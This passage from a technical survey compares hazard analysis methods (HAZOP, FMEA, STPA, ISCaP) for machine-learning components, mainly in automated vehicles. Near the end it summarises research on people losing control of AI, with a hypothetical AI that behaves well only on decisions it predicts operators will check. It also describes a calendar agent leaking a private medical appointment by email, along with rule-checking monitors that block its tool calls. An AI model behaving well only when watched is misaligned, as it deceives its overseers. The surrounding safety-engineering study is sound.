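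The preprint's table for emergency braking also contains a mistake that shows how much care the method needs. According to the table, if the radar reports the car ahead as farther away than it is, the system brakes too early, which may frustrate the driver. The system would actually brake too late and might hit the car. The row for a distance that is too short has the opposite mistake, so a reader who relied on the table would misjudge which error is dangerous. The corresponding rows for cruise control are correct.

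### A checklist of what makes images difficult

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied guide words to the whole process of vision to work out which situations a set of test images should contain. In its model, information passes through seven places where it can be lost: light sources, the medium that light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm.

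They described these seven places with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium or the texture of an object. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words, seven standard ones and ten about space and time. At least three of the authors covered each place, and the contributors then compared their interpretations. The 884 combinations produced 947 entries because some had several meanings. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis over a year.

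One entry combines "no" with the texture of an object. An object without texture looks uniform, so an algorithm cannot reliably match points on it between two images. Another entry combines "close" with reflectance. A mirror nearer the camera than expected fills more of the image, and the algorithm may mistake the reflection for a real scene.

Zendel and colleagues call all such circumstances hazards because they reduce the quality of the output. At the level of the whole system, most are closer to triggering conditions, since a mirror endangers nobody until a machine acts on an error caused by the reflection. The checklist is therefore most useful for filling in the "possible cause" column of an output table, but the team cannot use it to determine which of the resulting errors would injure someone.

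To check existing test data, the researchers chose stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries, rejected 552 as irrelevant, could not judge 106 from the images alone and kept 289. They then searched three well-known datasets for examples of those 289. The 2006 version of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes, contained 34, and the 2014 version contained 57. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor were missing from all three.

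Zendel and colleagues then tested whether the listed situations are difficult for stereo algorithms. The experts outlined the affected areas in the images, and the researchers measured how often six algorithms made large errors in those areas, in boxes of the same size at random positions, and in the whole image. Error rates in the random boxes were similar to those in the whole image, while rates in the outlined areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high. The results for KITTI varied most, because only 37% of the pixels in its outlined areas had a known correct distance.

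The experiment supports the claim that the experts marked difficult areas, but it does not show how much the checklist helped, because no second group marked the same images without it. An experienced researcher might have outlined many of the same mirrors and blank walls unaided.

A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017), reported that analysts could interpret the same general entry in considerably different ways. The researchers therefore wrote a shorter checklist of 117 entries specifically for stereo vision, describing precisely what an image must contain to satisfy each one. At least two people examined each dataset, and the researchers left out entries on which the experts disagreed. Across the Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI datasets, they found 48 of the 117 entries, while 50 appeared in none. The missing situations included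 a cracked lens, dried mud on one of the two cameras, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves obscuring the whole scene.

Under the new list, the KITTI images covered 14 of 117 entries, or 12%, compared with 26% in the earlier study. Coverage fell because the researchers had merged duplicate entries and now required that a difficult area be large enough and have known correct distances, not because the data had become worse. A coverage percentage therefore means little by itself, though it can help a team compare datasets if the same people apply the same list to each.

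### From the vehicle to the inside of the network

An analyst applying HAZOP to a detector's outputs may attribute a missed object to "misclassification" and stop there. Qi and colleagues developed HILLS to trace such causes further. It applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the learned component, and the inside of the network. The life cycle includes collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings and deploying the model.

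Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it. A camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object detector, and the vehicle plans its path from the result. One row from each level shows how the analysis changes:

| Level | Node | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
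| Life cycle | Manual labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Check the labels for plausibility |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of information from the image | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring values | Choose a suitable type of pooling |

Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because a wrong label cannot hurt anyone until a system uses the trained model. They reinterpreted some guide words for these levels, so "less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people cannot label) and "perturbed". "Perturbed" covers deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data, which an ordinary HAZOP might omit.

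At the lowest level, the team treats each layer as a node if the network has up to five layers, and groups layers into blocks by function if it has more. This level of analysis is the least convincing part of the method, because an entry such as "wrong extraction leads to wrong outputs" applies to nearly every network. The analyst cannot tell from it whether the vehicle will fail to detect the dock or detect one that isn't there. Qi and colleagues say that a team can stop before this level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the higher levels, where they assume mitigation is easier.

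The rows are more useful if the team can connect them, for example by tracing an erratic trajectory back to a labelling mistake. Qi and colleagues propose looking for matching guide words. "No action" at the system level and "no localisation" in the life cycle both contain "no", so the team should consider whether one causes the other. The researchers acknowledge that this works only in the ideal case, because choosing guide words is subjective and two experts may describe the same problem with different words.

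Qi and colleagues' second proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect's probability depends on its causes. They illustrate it with a fragment that uses made-up probabilities. In a real project, experts would have to supply the probabilities, and Qi and colleagues leave open how they would do this.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA starts with a list of parts instead of flows. For each part, the team writes down the ways it can fail and the causes and system effects of each failure. A brake actuator, for example, might stick open, stick closed or respond slowly. The team then rates the failures so it can deal with the most serious first.

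*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rating, in which the team scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. On scales from 1 to 10, a missed pedestrian might score 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives 320. A pedestrian detected where there is none might score 7, 5 and 4, which gives 140, so the team would work on the missed pedestrian first.

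Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) adapted FMEA to classifiers under the name CFMEA and demonstrated it in a case study from automated driving. An analyst can list the ways a classifier can confuse one class with another, instead of the ways a part can wear out. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and static object, six confusions are possible. A planner that receives "static object" for a cyclist may treat the cyclist as stationary and steer the vehicle into their path. If it receives "pedestrian" for a litter bin, it will probably slow the vehicle unnecessarily. Giving each confusion its own row in the table makes this difference in severity visible.

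Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work for the autonomous driving company Torc Robotics, instead adapt the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find what could go wrong at each stage of production. They treat model development as such a process and divide it into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from operation. They provide a template that already lists typical failures, causes and good practices for each step.

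For example, a delay when a team requests data can lead it to train the model on images from the wrong season. During validation, the team may use test data derived from the training data and so overestimate the model's reliability. After deployment, it may be unable to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. The recommended measures for these three failures are constraints on when and where to collect data, an independent test set, and a rollback function.

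Some of the template's measures fit their failures less well. Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated feature engineering, which generates new input variables, for incorrectly scaled data, but this would not necessarily correct the scaling. They recommend tuning the settings when the wrong algorithm has been chosen, but this may only improve a model that remains unsuitable. A team that copies such rows could record a failure as controlled when it is not. Schmitt and colleagues intend teams to adapt the template, and they leave demonstrating its benefits on a real project to future work.

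### What each kind of table misses

Suppose a team analyses both the outputs and the development pipeline of the pedestrian detector. When the team reaches the guide word "intermittent" in the output table, it asks what happens if a box disappears for half a second. It may discover that the planner deletes the person's past movement, as Uber's software did when an object's label changed. A review of the pipeline would give the team no reason to look at the planner, because this problem could occur even if the team had collected, labelled and tested its data perfectly.

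The pipeline table helps with a different problem. Suppose the team recorded a hundred drives and divided the images at random between training and testing. Neighbouring images from the same drive, showing the same people, would then appear in both sets, and the detector would do better in the test than on new streets. The output table already has a row for a missed pedestrian, but its wording would not reveal this problem, and the team would give the row too low an occurrence rating because the rating came from the flawed test.

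The two tables work best when the team connects them. For a missed person in reflective clothing, the output table gives the consequence for the vehicle, and the pipeline table lists possible causes: nobody requested images of such clothing at night, the people labelling the images overlooked it, or the preprocessing removed the bright strips. Each cause needs a different repair. A validation set without such images would explain why nobody noticed the problem. The ML FMEA template also has a column for the effect on the larger system, which a team can fill in properly only after working out what a bad output does to the vehicle.

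### Long lists, combined deviations and subjective ratings

The tables quickly become long. For lane centring alone, Molloy and McDermid considered six parameters and recorded 26 deviations on three types of road, which makes 78 cases. They recommend adding a column for operating modes, because the same error can have different effects when a car sets off from a standstill and when it holds its speed. Two modes would double the number of cases to 156, without considering weather or lighting. A classifier with 20 classes can mistake one class for another in 380 ways. Long tables also make testing harder. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests using CV-HAZOP's entries to judge whether test data are complete, but warns of a combinatorial explosion when engineers try to sample data for all of them.

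Molloy and McDermid suggest describing the system at a suitable level of detail and skipping guide words that only repeat an earlier result. They also hope that companies can share much of the work. In civil aviation, engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. For example, the Airbus A380 has steerable landing gear, so engineers had to add the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. A shared list for lane centring could work similarly, with each manufacturer adding the weaknesses of its own sensors and models.

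A longer list does not cover combinations of deviations, because each row normally contains only one. Fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so an analyst who relies on the scanner to correct the camera may be too optimistic. Molloy and McDermid consider such common causes important but leave them outside their method. The tables also give little information about duration. The guide word "intermittent" prompts an analyst to consider lost detections, but working out how many a vehicle can tolerate requires a model of its motion.

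HAZOP can also miss hazards in learned components because it is based on the assumption that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. In the earlier roadworks example, the team would find no deviation if it had written the design intent in terms of painted lines instead of the boundary that currently applies.

The ratings in an FMEA look more precise than they are. A fatal failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection has a risk priority number of 60, the same as a nuisance rated 3, 5 and 4. If a second analyst rates the fatal failure 4 for occurrence and 5 for detection, its number rises to 200. For a learned component, the occurrence rating also changes with the conditions, as in the earlier example of a detector that misses far more people by night than by day. In a pipeline table, it is often unclear what occurrence means, because a team either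 requested winter images for this model or forgot to, and few organisations have built enough similar models to know how often teams forget. Teams can reduce the problem by reviewing every high-severity failure, whatever its risk priority number.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* stresses that the quality of a HAZOP similarly depends on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together. Neither Molloy and McDermid nor Qi and colleagues report a trial in which separate teams analysed the same system with different methods. Their examples show that engineers can fill in the tables, but not that one set of guide words uncovers more real hazards than another.

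Given a description of the system, a language model can draft meanings, causes and mitigations for hundreds of combinations in far less time than the year CV-HAZOP took. This would help most with odd combinations that tired analysts might skip. But a generated row can sound plausible and still reverse cause and effect, like the rows on radar distance, so an engineer would have to check each one against the actual design. Three drafts from the same model are also a poor substitute for three experts working separately, because the drafts are likely to leave out the same things. It is safer for the experts to write their own rows before they see the model's, so that its suggestions add to their list without biasing it.

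## Listing unsafe control actions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a top-down method in which analysts start from the losses and look for commands that could lead to them, whereas in HAZOP and FMEA they start from a part or a flow and look for ways it could go wrong. Engineers have used STPA in aerospace, nuclear power and defence.

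### Accidents in which nothing failed

In September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. To detect a landing, the Airbus A320's software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In the crosswind one side touched down first, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reverse thrusters for nine, by which point the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas (2018) stresses that the software operated as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

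STPA explains such accidents as failures of control. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, a stored representation of the current situation, and a control algorithm uses the model to choose the next command. In Warsaw, the process model showed that the aircraft was still in flight, when withholding the brakes is correct. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. A false touchdown signal from the landing legs led the process model to show that the spacecraft had landed.

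A learned perception component can cause an accident in the same way. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the braking controller's process model shows an empty lane, and even a correct control algorithm will not apply the brakes.

### The steps, applied to emergency braking

The analyst first lists the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Two hazards illustrate the method here. In H-1, the vehicle approaches a person in its path without braking in time. In H-2, it brakes hard unnecessarily while another vehicle is close behind.

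The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the vehicle must brake in time for any person in its path". Further constraints state what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For H-2, the system must detect the needless braking and end it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because a team that writes "install a second camera" may never consider better solutions.

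The second step is to draw the control structure. Each controller is drawn above whatever it controls, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. The driver is at the top, the braking controller in the middle and the brakes at the bottom. The learned detector belongs on an upward arrow, between the camera and the braking controller. The drawing can already expose a flaw. Here, the driver can press the accelerator while the controller is braking, so engineers have to decide which command takes priority.

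In the third step, the analyst goes through every command and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe because the controller withholds it, gives it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The braking command has at least five unsafe forms:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Controller does not command braking when a person is in the vehicle's path | H-1 |
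| Given | Controller commands hard braking when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind | H-2 |
| Given, but too weak | Controller commands too little braking to stop before a person in the path | H-1 |
| Mistimed | Controller commands braking when the vehicle is already too close to a person to stop | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | Controller releases the brakes while a person is still in the path | H-1 |

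Each entry in the table needs a context, because no command is unsafe in every situation. Leveson and Thomas say the context must describe the actual state of the world, such as "a person is in the path", rather than the controller's estimate of it. A detector's error therefore never appears in this table. The analyst records it in the next step, as one possible cause of the unsafe command.

Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, so they keep the first row in the table even though an alert driver might brake. If they removed every command that a safeguard could correct, they would miss the cases where the safeguard also fails.

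Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but nobody can prove that a list of contexts is complete. They describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferries in port. An analyst could easily write "Device disables the car when nobody is stealing it", but would still have to identify a ferry crossing as a context where this could happen.

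In the fourth step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which feedback can leave a controller with a wrong process model, and all of them apply to a learned detector:

- The feedback is wrong. The detector outputs no box for a person in dark clothes.
- The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it. The detector finds the person, but the planner discards the box as a brief glitch.
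- The feedback is late. The computer is overloaded, and the box arrives half a second after the image.
- The feedback does not exist. Mud covers the lens, and no part of the system measures whether the camera can see.

Only the first of these is a detector error, so a better detector would leave the other three scenarios untouched.

A command can also cause the misleading feedback that follows it. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's anti-skid system briefly stops the wheels during landing. The automatic brake controller reads a wheel speed of zero, registers the aircraft as stationary and stops braking. Something similar could happen in a car. Hard braking tips the nose down, the person moves towards the edge of the camera image, the detector loses them, and the controller releases the brakes. Studying the detector alone would probably not reveal this, because the cause is how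 the car responds to the detector's output.

Other scenarios begin with a correct command. For example, the controller may command full braking in time, but the road is icy and the vehicle slides into the person.

Finally, the analyst inverts each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. At 50 km/h, a car that can decelerate at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, plus almost 3 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The mistimed command in the table therefore becomes a constraint that, on a dry road at that speed, the controller must command full braking while the car is still at least 15 metres from the person. The scenarios lead to further constraints, such as a requirement to detect a blocked lens.

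The work grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### When the learned component gives the commands

A learned component can also be the controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. Because the network issues the steering commands, it appears in the control structure as a controller and has its own rows in the table of unsafe control actions.

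Three other controllers can override this network: a software filter that alters dangerous commands, a set of automatic cut-offs, and a safety pilot on board. Each can also give an unsafe command, so the analysis has to cover them as well. For example, the filter might command a swerve away from the lead aircraft just as the pilot takes over. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a similar example from ordinary software, treating an output check that suppresses correct answers as an unsafe control action.

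The flight test also shows that constraints need careful wording. If the only constraint is a minimum distance between the aircraft, the rear aircraft could satisfy it by being exactly at that distance, yet be closing too fast to avoid a collision, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. The constraint therefore has to exclude every state from which the aircraft can no longer recover.

Loss scenarios are harder to write for a learned controller. With a conventional controller, an analyst can separate a wrong process model from a faulty control algorithm. A network that turns sensor readings directly into commands may not have these separate parts, so the analyst can often say only that the network output the wrong command.

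### DeepSTPA: causes in development and inside the network

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of earlier uses of STPA on systems with learned components. The search found 144 papers, 31 of which combined the two subjects. Road vehicles were the most common application, followed by robots and ships. All 31 papers derived safety requirements, but only four also derived test cases.

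Only two of the 31 papers surveyed modelled the development of the system as well as its operation, and none analysed the inside of a component. Qi and colleagues argue that this approach is enough for conventional parts, because engineers understand their design well. But the root cause of a learned component's error may lie in its data, training or architecture, and engineers cannot find it just by watching the system fail in operation.

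DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for the development process and for the inside of the network, much as HILLS extended HAZOP. In the development loops, the developers are the controllers, and their decisions about data, rewards and training settings are the control actions. Inside the network, each layer passes its result to the next.

The case study is an emergency braking system that learned by reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the future reward of each possible braking action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA identifies the unsafe control action that the component does not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds four entries:

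| Where | Entry | Could an engineer act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | The reward function is incomplete | Yes, by adding the missing goal |
| Training | The training settings are wrong | Only after finding out which setting is wrong |
| Convolutional layer, which extracts features from the input | The layer's window or step size is too large, so it extracts too little information | Yes, by retraining with smaller values and comparing results |
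| Output layer | The estimated reward differs from the true one | Hardly, because the true value is unknown |

(The last column is an assessment of the entries and does not come from the case study.)

The reward entry is the most useful. If the reward penalises collisions but not needless braking, the trained system may brake whenever it is uncertain, which leads to H-2. The developers can fix the reward before they train the system again, but they would not find this problem by analysing only the finished vehicle.

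The layer entries are weaker, partly because of their form. "The step size is too large" includes no command or context, so under Leveson and Thomas's rules it is a possible cause and belongs in a loss scenario. It also doesn't specify how large is too large. To make it useful, an engineer has to connect it to a hazard. Suppose a distant pedestrian is 24 pixels tall and the network's layers together shrink the image by a factor of 32. The pedestrian is then less than one cell tall in the final grid, and the network may miss them. The engineer now has a distance at which to expect misses, a test to confirm it and a design change to try.

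The entry about estimated rewards offers no such route, because the estimates of every network of this type differ somewhat from the true rewards. Qi and colleagues suggest general remedies in training: varying the data, balancing exploring new actions against using known ones, replaying past experience, and giving more frequent rewards. Their diagram of the training process already includes an exploration policy and a store of past experience, so two of the four recommendations add little.

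Layer-level causes are therefore worth listing if an engineer can measure them, link them to a hazard and change them. A carmaker that buys a finished detector from a supplier can seldom change these causes, so it gains more from a loss scenario that leads it to add a second sensor or lower the car's speed.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially". These are their own ratings, and they did not count hazards or have independent teams try both methods. They also rate DeepSTPA as high in time, cost and difficulty, and STPA as low.

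### RL-STPA: replacing the diagram with experiments

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem differently, by dividing the mission into phases that replace the usual control structure. In each phase, it tests the trained policy, the network that maps observations to actions, under increasingly difficult conditions and looks for those in which the policy becomes dangerous. It does not try to explain what happens inside the policy.

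One study applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis to a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle, and breaking this limit is one of three hazards. The study divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. Because the policy has no separate "avoid" command, the study treated the whole avoidance manoeuvre as the control action. This action is unsafe if the drone fails to avoid a tree, swerves when there is no tree, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly.

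The drone flew past a single tree 20 times in each test condition:

| Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance that was too strong or too weak. This describes the drone's behavior but doesn't explain it. They acknowledge they can correlate failures with conditions such as wind but cannot fully explain the network's decisions.

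In the easiest test, with still air and one tree, the drone completed every run without crashing. But it also came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the analysts had defined as a hazard at the start. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this, so it helps to write down hazards before testing.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. Their results don't support this, because the drone broke the separation limit even without wind, and one run in 20 failed at 4.5 m/s. Twenty runs are also too few to support a safety claim, since a drone that fails on 14% of its flights would still complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

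In response to the findings, the developers added a training penalty for flying too close to obstacles and three million more training steps at each wind level. Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of this retraining to a later paper, so it is unknown whether the changes removed the hazard.

### A calendar agent and its constraints

STPA also suits software agents in which a language model decides which tools to use. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list calendar events, change an event and send an email.

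In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to their calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works correctly and no attacker is involved. The harm comes from combining the tools, which sends private calendar text to people who should not see it.

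Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA loosely. They identified the people whom the agent affects, wrote down what those people value and turned each value into a loss. From the losses they derived requirements, and then rules precise enough for a program to enforce:

| | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The user's private information leaks | Attendees learn of a change too late |
| Hazardous behaviour | An email includes private information | The agent changes an event without promptly telling the attendees |
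| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees of every change |
| Enforceable rule | No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change |

The privacy rule treats the details of every event as private from anyone who is not attending, so it does not rely on a model to recognise that a medical appointment is sensitive. The same restriction applies to anything derived from those details. A separate program would check each tool call against the rules before it runs, and would block it, allow it, require another call after it or ask the user to confirm.

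To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the agent and its tools and had a program search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees. This guarantee covers only the model. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a real agent, and private data could still leak if a tool labeled it as public.

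The two rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But an agent usually has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this policy would stop it from sending the emails that the second rule requires. They also suggest a more flexible policy of hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

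*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to carry out STPA. The tool's hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Each hazard yields a constraint, such as a ban on sending a report before someone has resolved the errors.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, extend the method to people losing control of an AI system. Here the human operators are the controller, and the AI is part of the process they control. The paper provides a table of prompts for writing loss scenarios. In a hypothetical system that scans chats for bomb threats, for example, the AI might predict which of its decisions the operators will check and behave well only on those. The feedback the operators receive would then be misleading, and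 they would see no reason to intervene. The table covers one simple control loop during operation, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim it is complete.

### How much depends on the diagram

Apart from RL-STPA and the calendar agent, all these analyses start from a control structure that somebody drew. Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about what controls what usually matter little. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, the table of unsafe control actions will omit it, but when writing loss scenarios the analyst will still consider what happens if it is missing or late.

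This reassurance applies to arrows with the wrong label, but not to missing arrows. If the diagram for emergency braking has no link from the brakes back to the camera's view, nothing prompts the analyst to consider that hard braking could hide the pedestrian. Conversely, Qi and colleagues say that their method, DeepSTPA, finds more causes because its diagram contains more control actions.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that this significantly affects the outcome. It recommends fixed steps for drawing the control structure, but includes no trial in which several analysts work separately on the same system. In *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), the engineers changed their system's architecture several times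 because drawing the control structure revealed flaws. They found the method useful, but concluded that the analysis's completeness still depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

The search for unsafe control actions begins after the diagram is finished, and *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for loss scenarios, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps.

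Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. For details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. A team can check its own results with little effort by having two analysts draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before anyone fills in a table. Every arrow that appears in only one drawing marks a group of hazards that the other analyst would have missed.

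## Working out which sequences of errors cause a crash

From a table of deviations or unsafe control actions, a team can learn that missing a car ahead is dangerous, but not how many misses cause a crash. A detector may produce ten outputs a second, and even a good one gets some of them wrong, so a requirement of no misses would rule out every detector. The team needs to know which sequences of errors the rest of the vehicle can handle without crashing. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper on the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, notes that researchers had not sufficiently studied how perception errors relate to collisions.

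### Why a single wrong frame is rarely hazardous

A frame is one sensor reading, such as a camera image or a scan from a lidar (a laser distance sensor), together with the detector's output for it. The detector usually passes its output to a tracker, which links detections over time into a record of each object's movement. The tracker keeps an object's record for several frames after the detector loses the object, so the planner still receives the record of a car that the detector has just missed. If the tracker drops the car, harder braking afterwards can still make up for a short gap in tracking.

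This kind of correction also works for small errors that last. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated what happens when a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and always brakes 14% less than it should. The vehicle gets closer than planned, so the controller commands stronger braking, and the vehicle overshoots its intended stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. Even if it brakes at half the required level, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which is safe if the intended stopping point is 5 m behind the car.

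### Pairing a scenario with a sequence of errors

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a misperception as a frame for which the component's output differs from the correct one. A scenario is sensitive if some behaviour of the vehicle in it would lead to a crash. A hazardous misperception pattern, or hazardous error pattern, pairs a sensitive scenario with the set of misperception sequences that would cause that behaviour.

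For example, a vehicle waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic behaves dangerously if it starts turning when an oncoming car is too close. The detector could cause this by missing the oncoming car for several frames, or by misplacing it so that the tracker calculates too low a speed. The same errors would not cause this if the vehicle were parked.

The set must contain every error sequence that could cause the crash in that scenario, or the analysis will underestimate the risk. It may also contain harmless sequences, which only make the result more pessimistic. Engineers can use fault trees and failure-mode tables to support the claim that the set is complete. They can also simulate many random examples of the scenario and check that every crash contains a sequence in the set.

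Salay and colleagues built these patterns into the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for the part of a safety case that connects a vehicle's crash rate to a detector's test results. They found this part missing from earlier work. One earlier template, for instance, had a top-level claim about crashes per million miles and a lower-level claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no calculation connecting them.

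### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues demonstrated ISCaP on a vehicle that approaches a stopped car. The learned component is PointPillars, a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar scans. It processes ten scans a second. The vehicle's top speed is 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). The vehicle normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² to stop 4 m behind the other car, and in an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s².

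The dangerous behaviour is an interruption in braking. Salay and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, at 3.02 m/s², while the stopped car is missing from its model of the road. Using physics and simulation, they found that an interruption is most dangerous when it begins 19.65 m from the stopped car, where 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a crash.

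Their figures allow a check by hand. At 19.65 m, a vehicle that has braked normally is still travelling at 7.9 m/s:

| Moment | Speed | Distance to the stopped car | Distance needed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption begins | 7.9 m/s | 19.65 m | 11.0 m |
| After 4 frames | 9.1 m/s | 16.2 m | 14.6 m |
| After 5 frames | 9.4 m/s | 15.3 m | 15.6 m |

After four frames, the vehicle can still stop with 1.6 m to spare, but after five, it needs about 0.3 m more than it has. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car at least 5 + 9 = 14 times to cause the crash. Salay and colleagues therefore defined the error pattern as 14 or more misses, consecutive or not, during one approach.

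The nine extra frames are available only if the tracker has already found the stopped car. If the car first comes into view 34.7 m away, when normal braking should begin, and the detector misses it from the first frame, the tracker has no record to maintain. By the same figures, a vehicle at top speed can then no longer stop in time after 12 misses, so the limit of 14 is slightly too high for cars that appear late.

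### From missed frames to a crash rate

ISCaP calculates the probability of a crash from one pattern as a product of three factors:

**probability of a crash = crash rate × error-pattern rate × scenario exposure**

The crash rate is the probability that an approach containing the error pattern ends in a crash. Salay and colleagues set it to 1, although some sequences of 14 scattered misses are harmless. The scenario exposure is how often the vehicle approaches a stopped car. They assumed a stopped car at every intersection and 500 m between intersections. At top speed the vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022 per frame.

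Of the three factors, only the error-pattern rate normally depends on the detector. ISCaP splits this rate by perception-only conditions, which affect what the detector receives but not how the vehicle has to move. Analysts could take such conditions from a checklist like CV-HAZOP. The case study used only one condition, crowded scenes, defined as scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes and called all other scenes nominal.

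They then measured how often PointPillars missed the car directly ahead in each condition. This is what they call a risk-aware performance metric, because it counts only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. A missed cyclist on the pavement would lower recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but would not affect this metric. The test frames came from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe on clear summer days.

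A miss rate for single frames still has to become a probability for the whole approach. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, because a vehicle that slows from 11.11 m/s at 2.01 m/s² takes about 5.5 seconds to stop. If each frame has the same miss probability p, and a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

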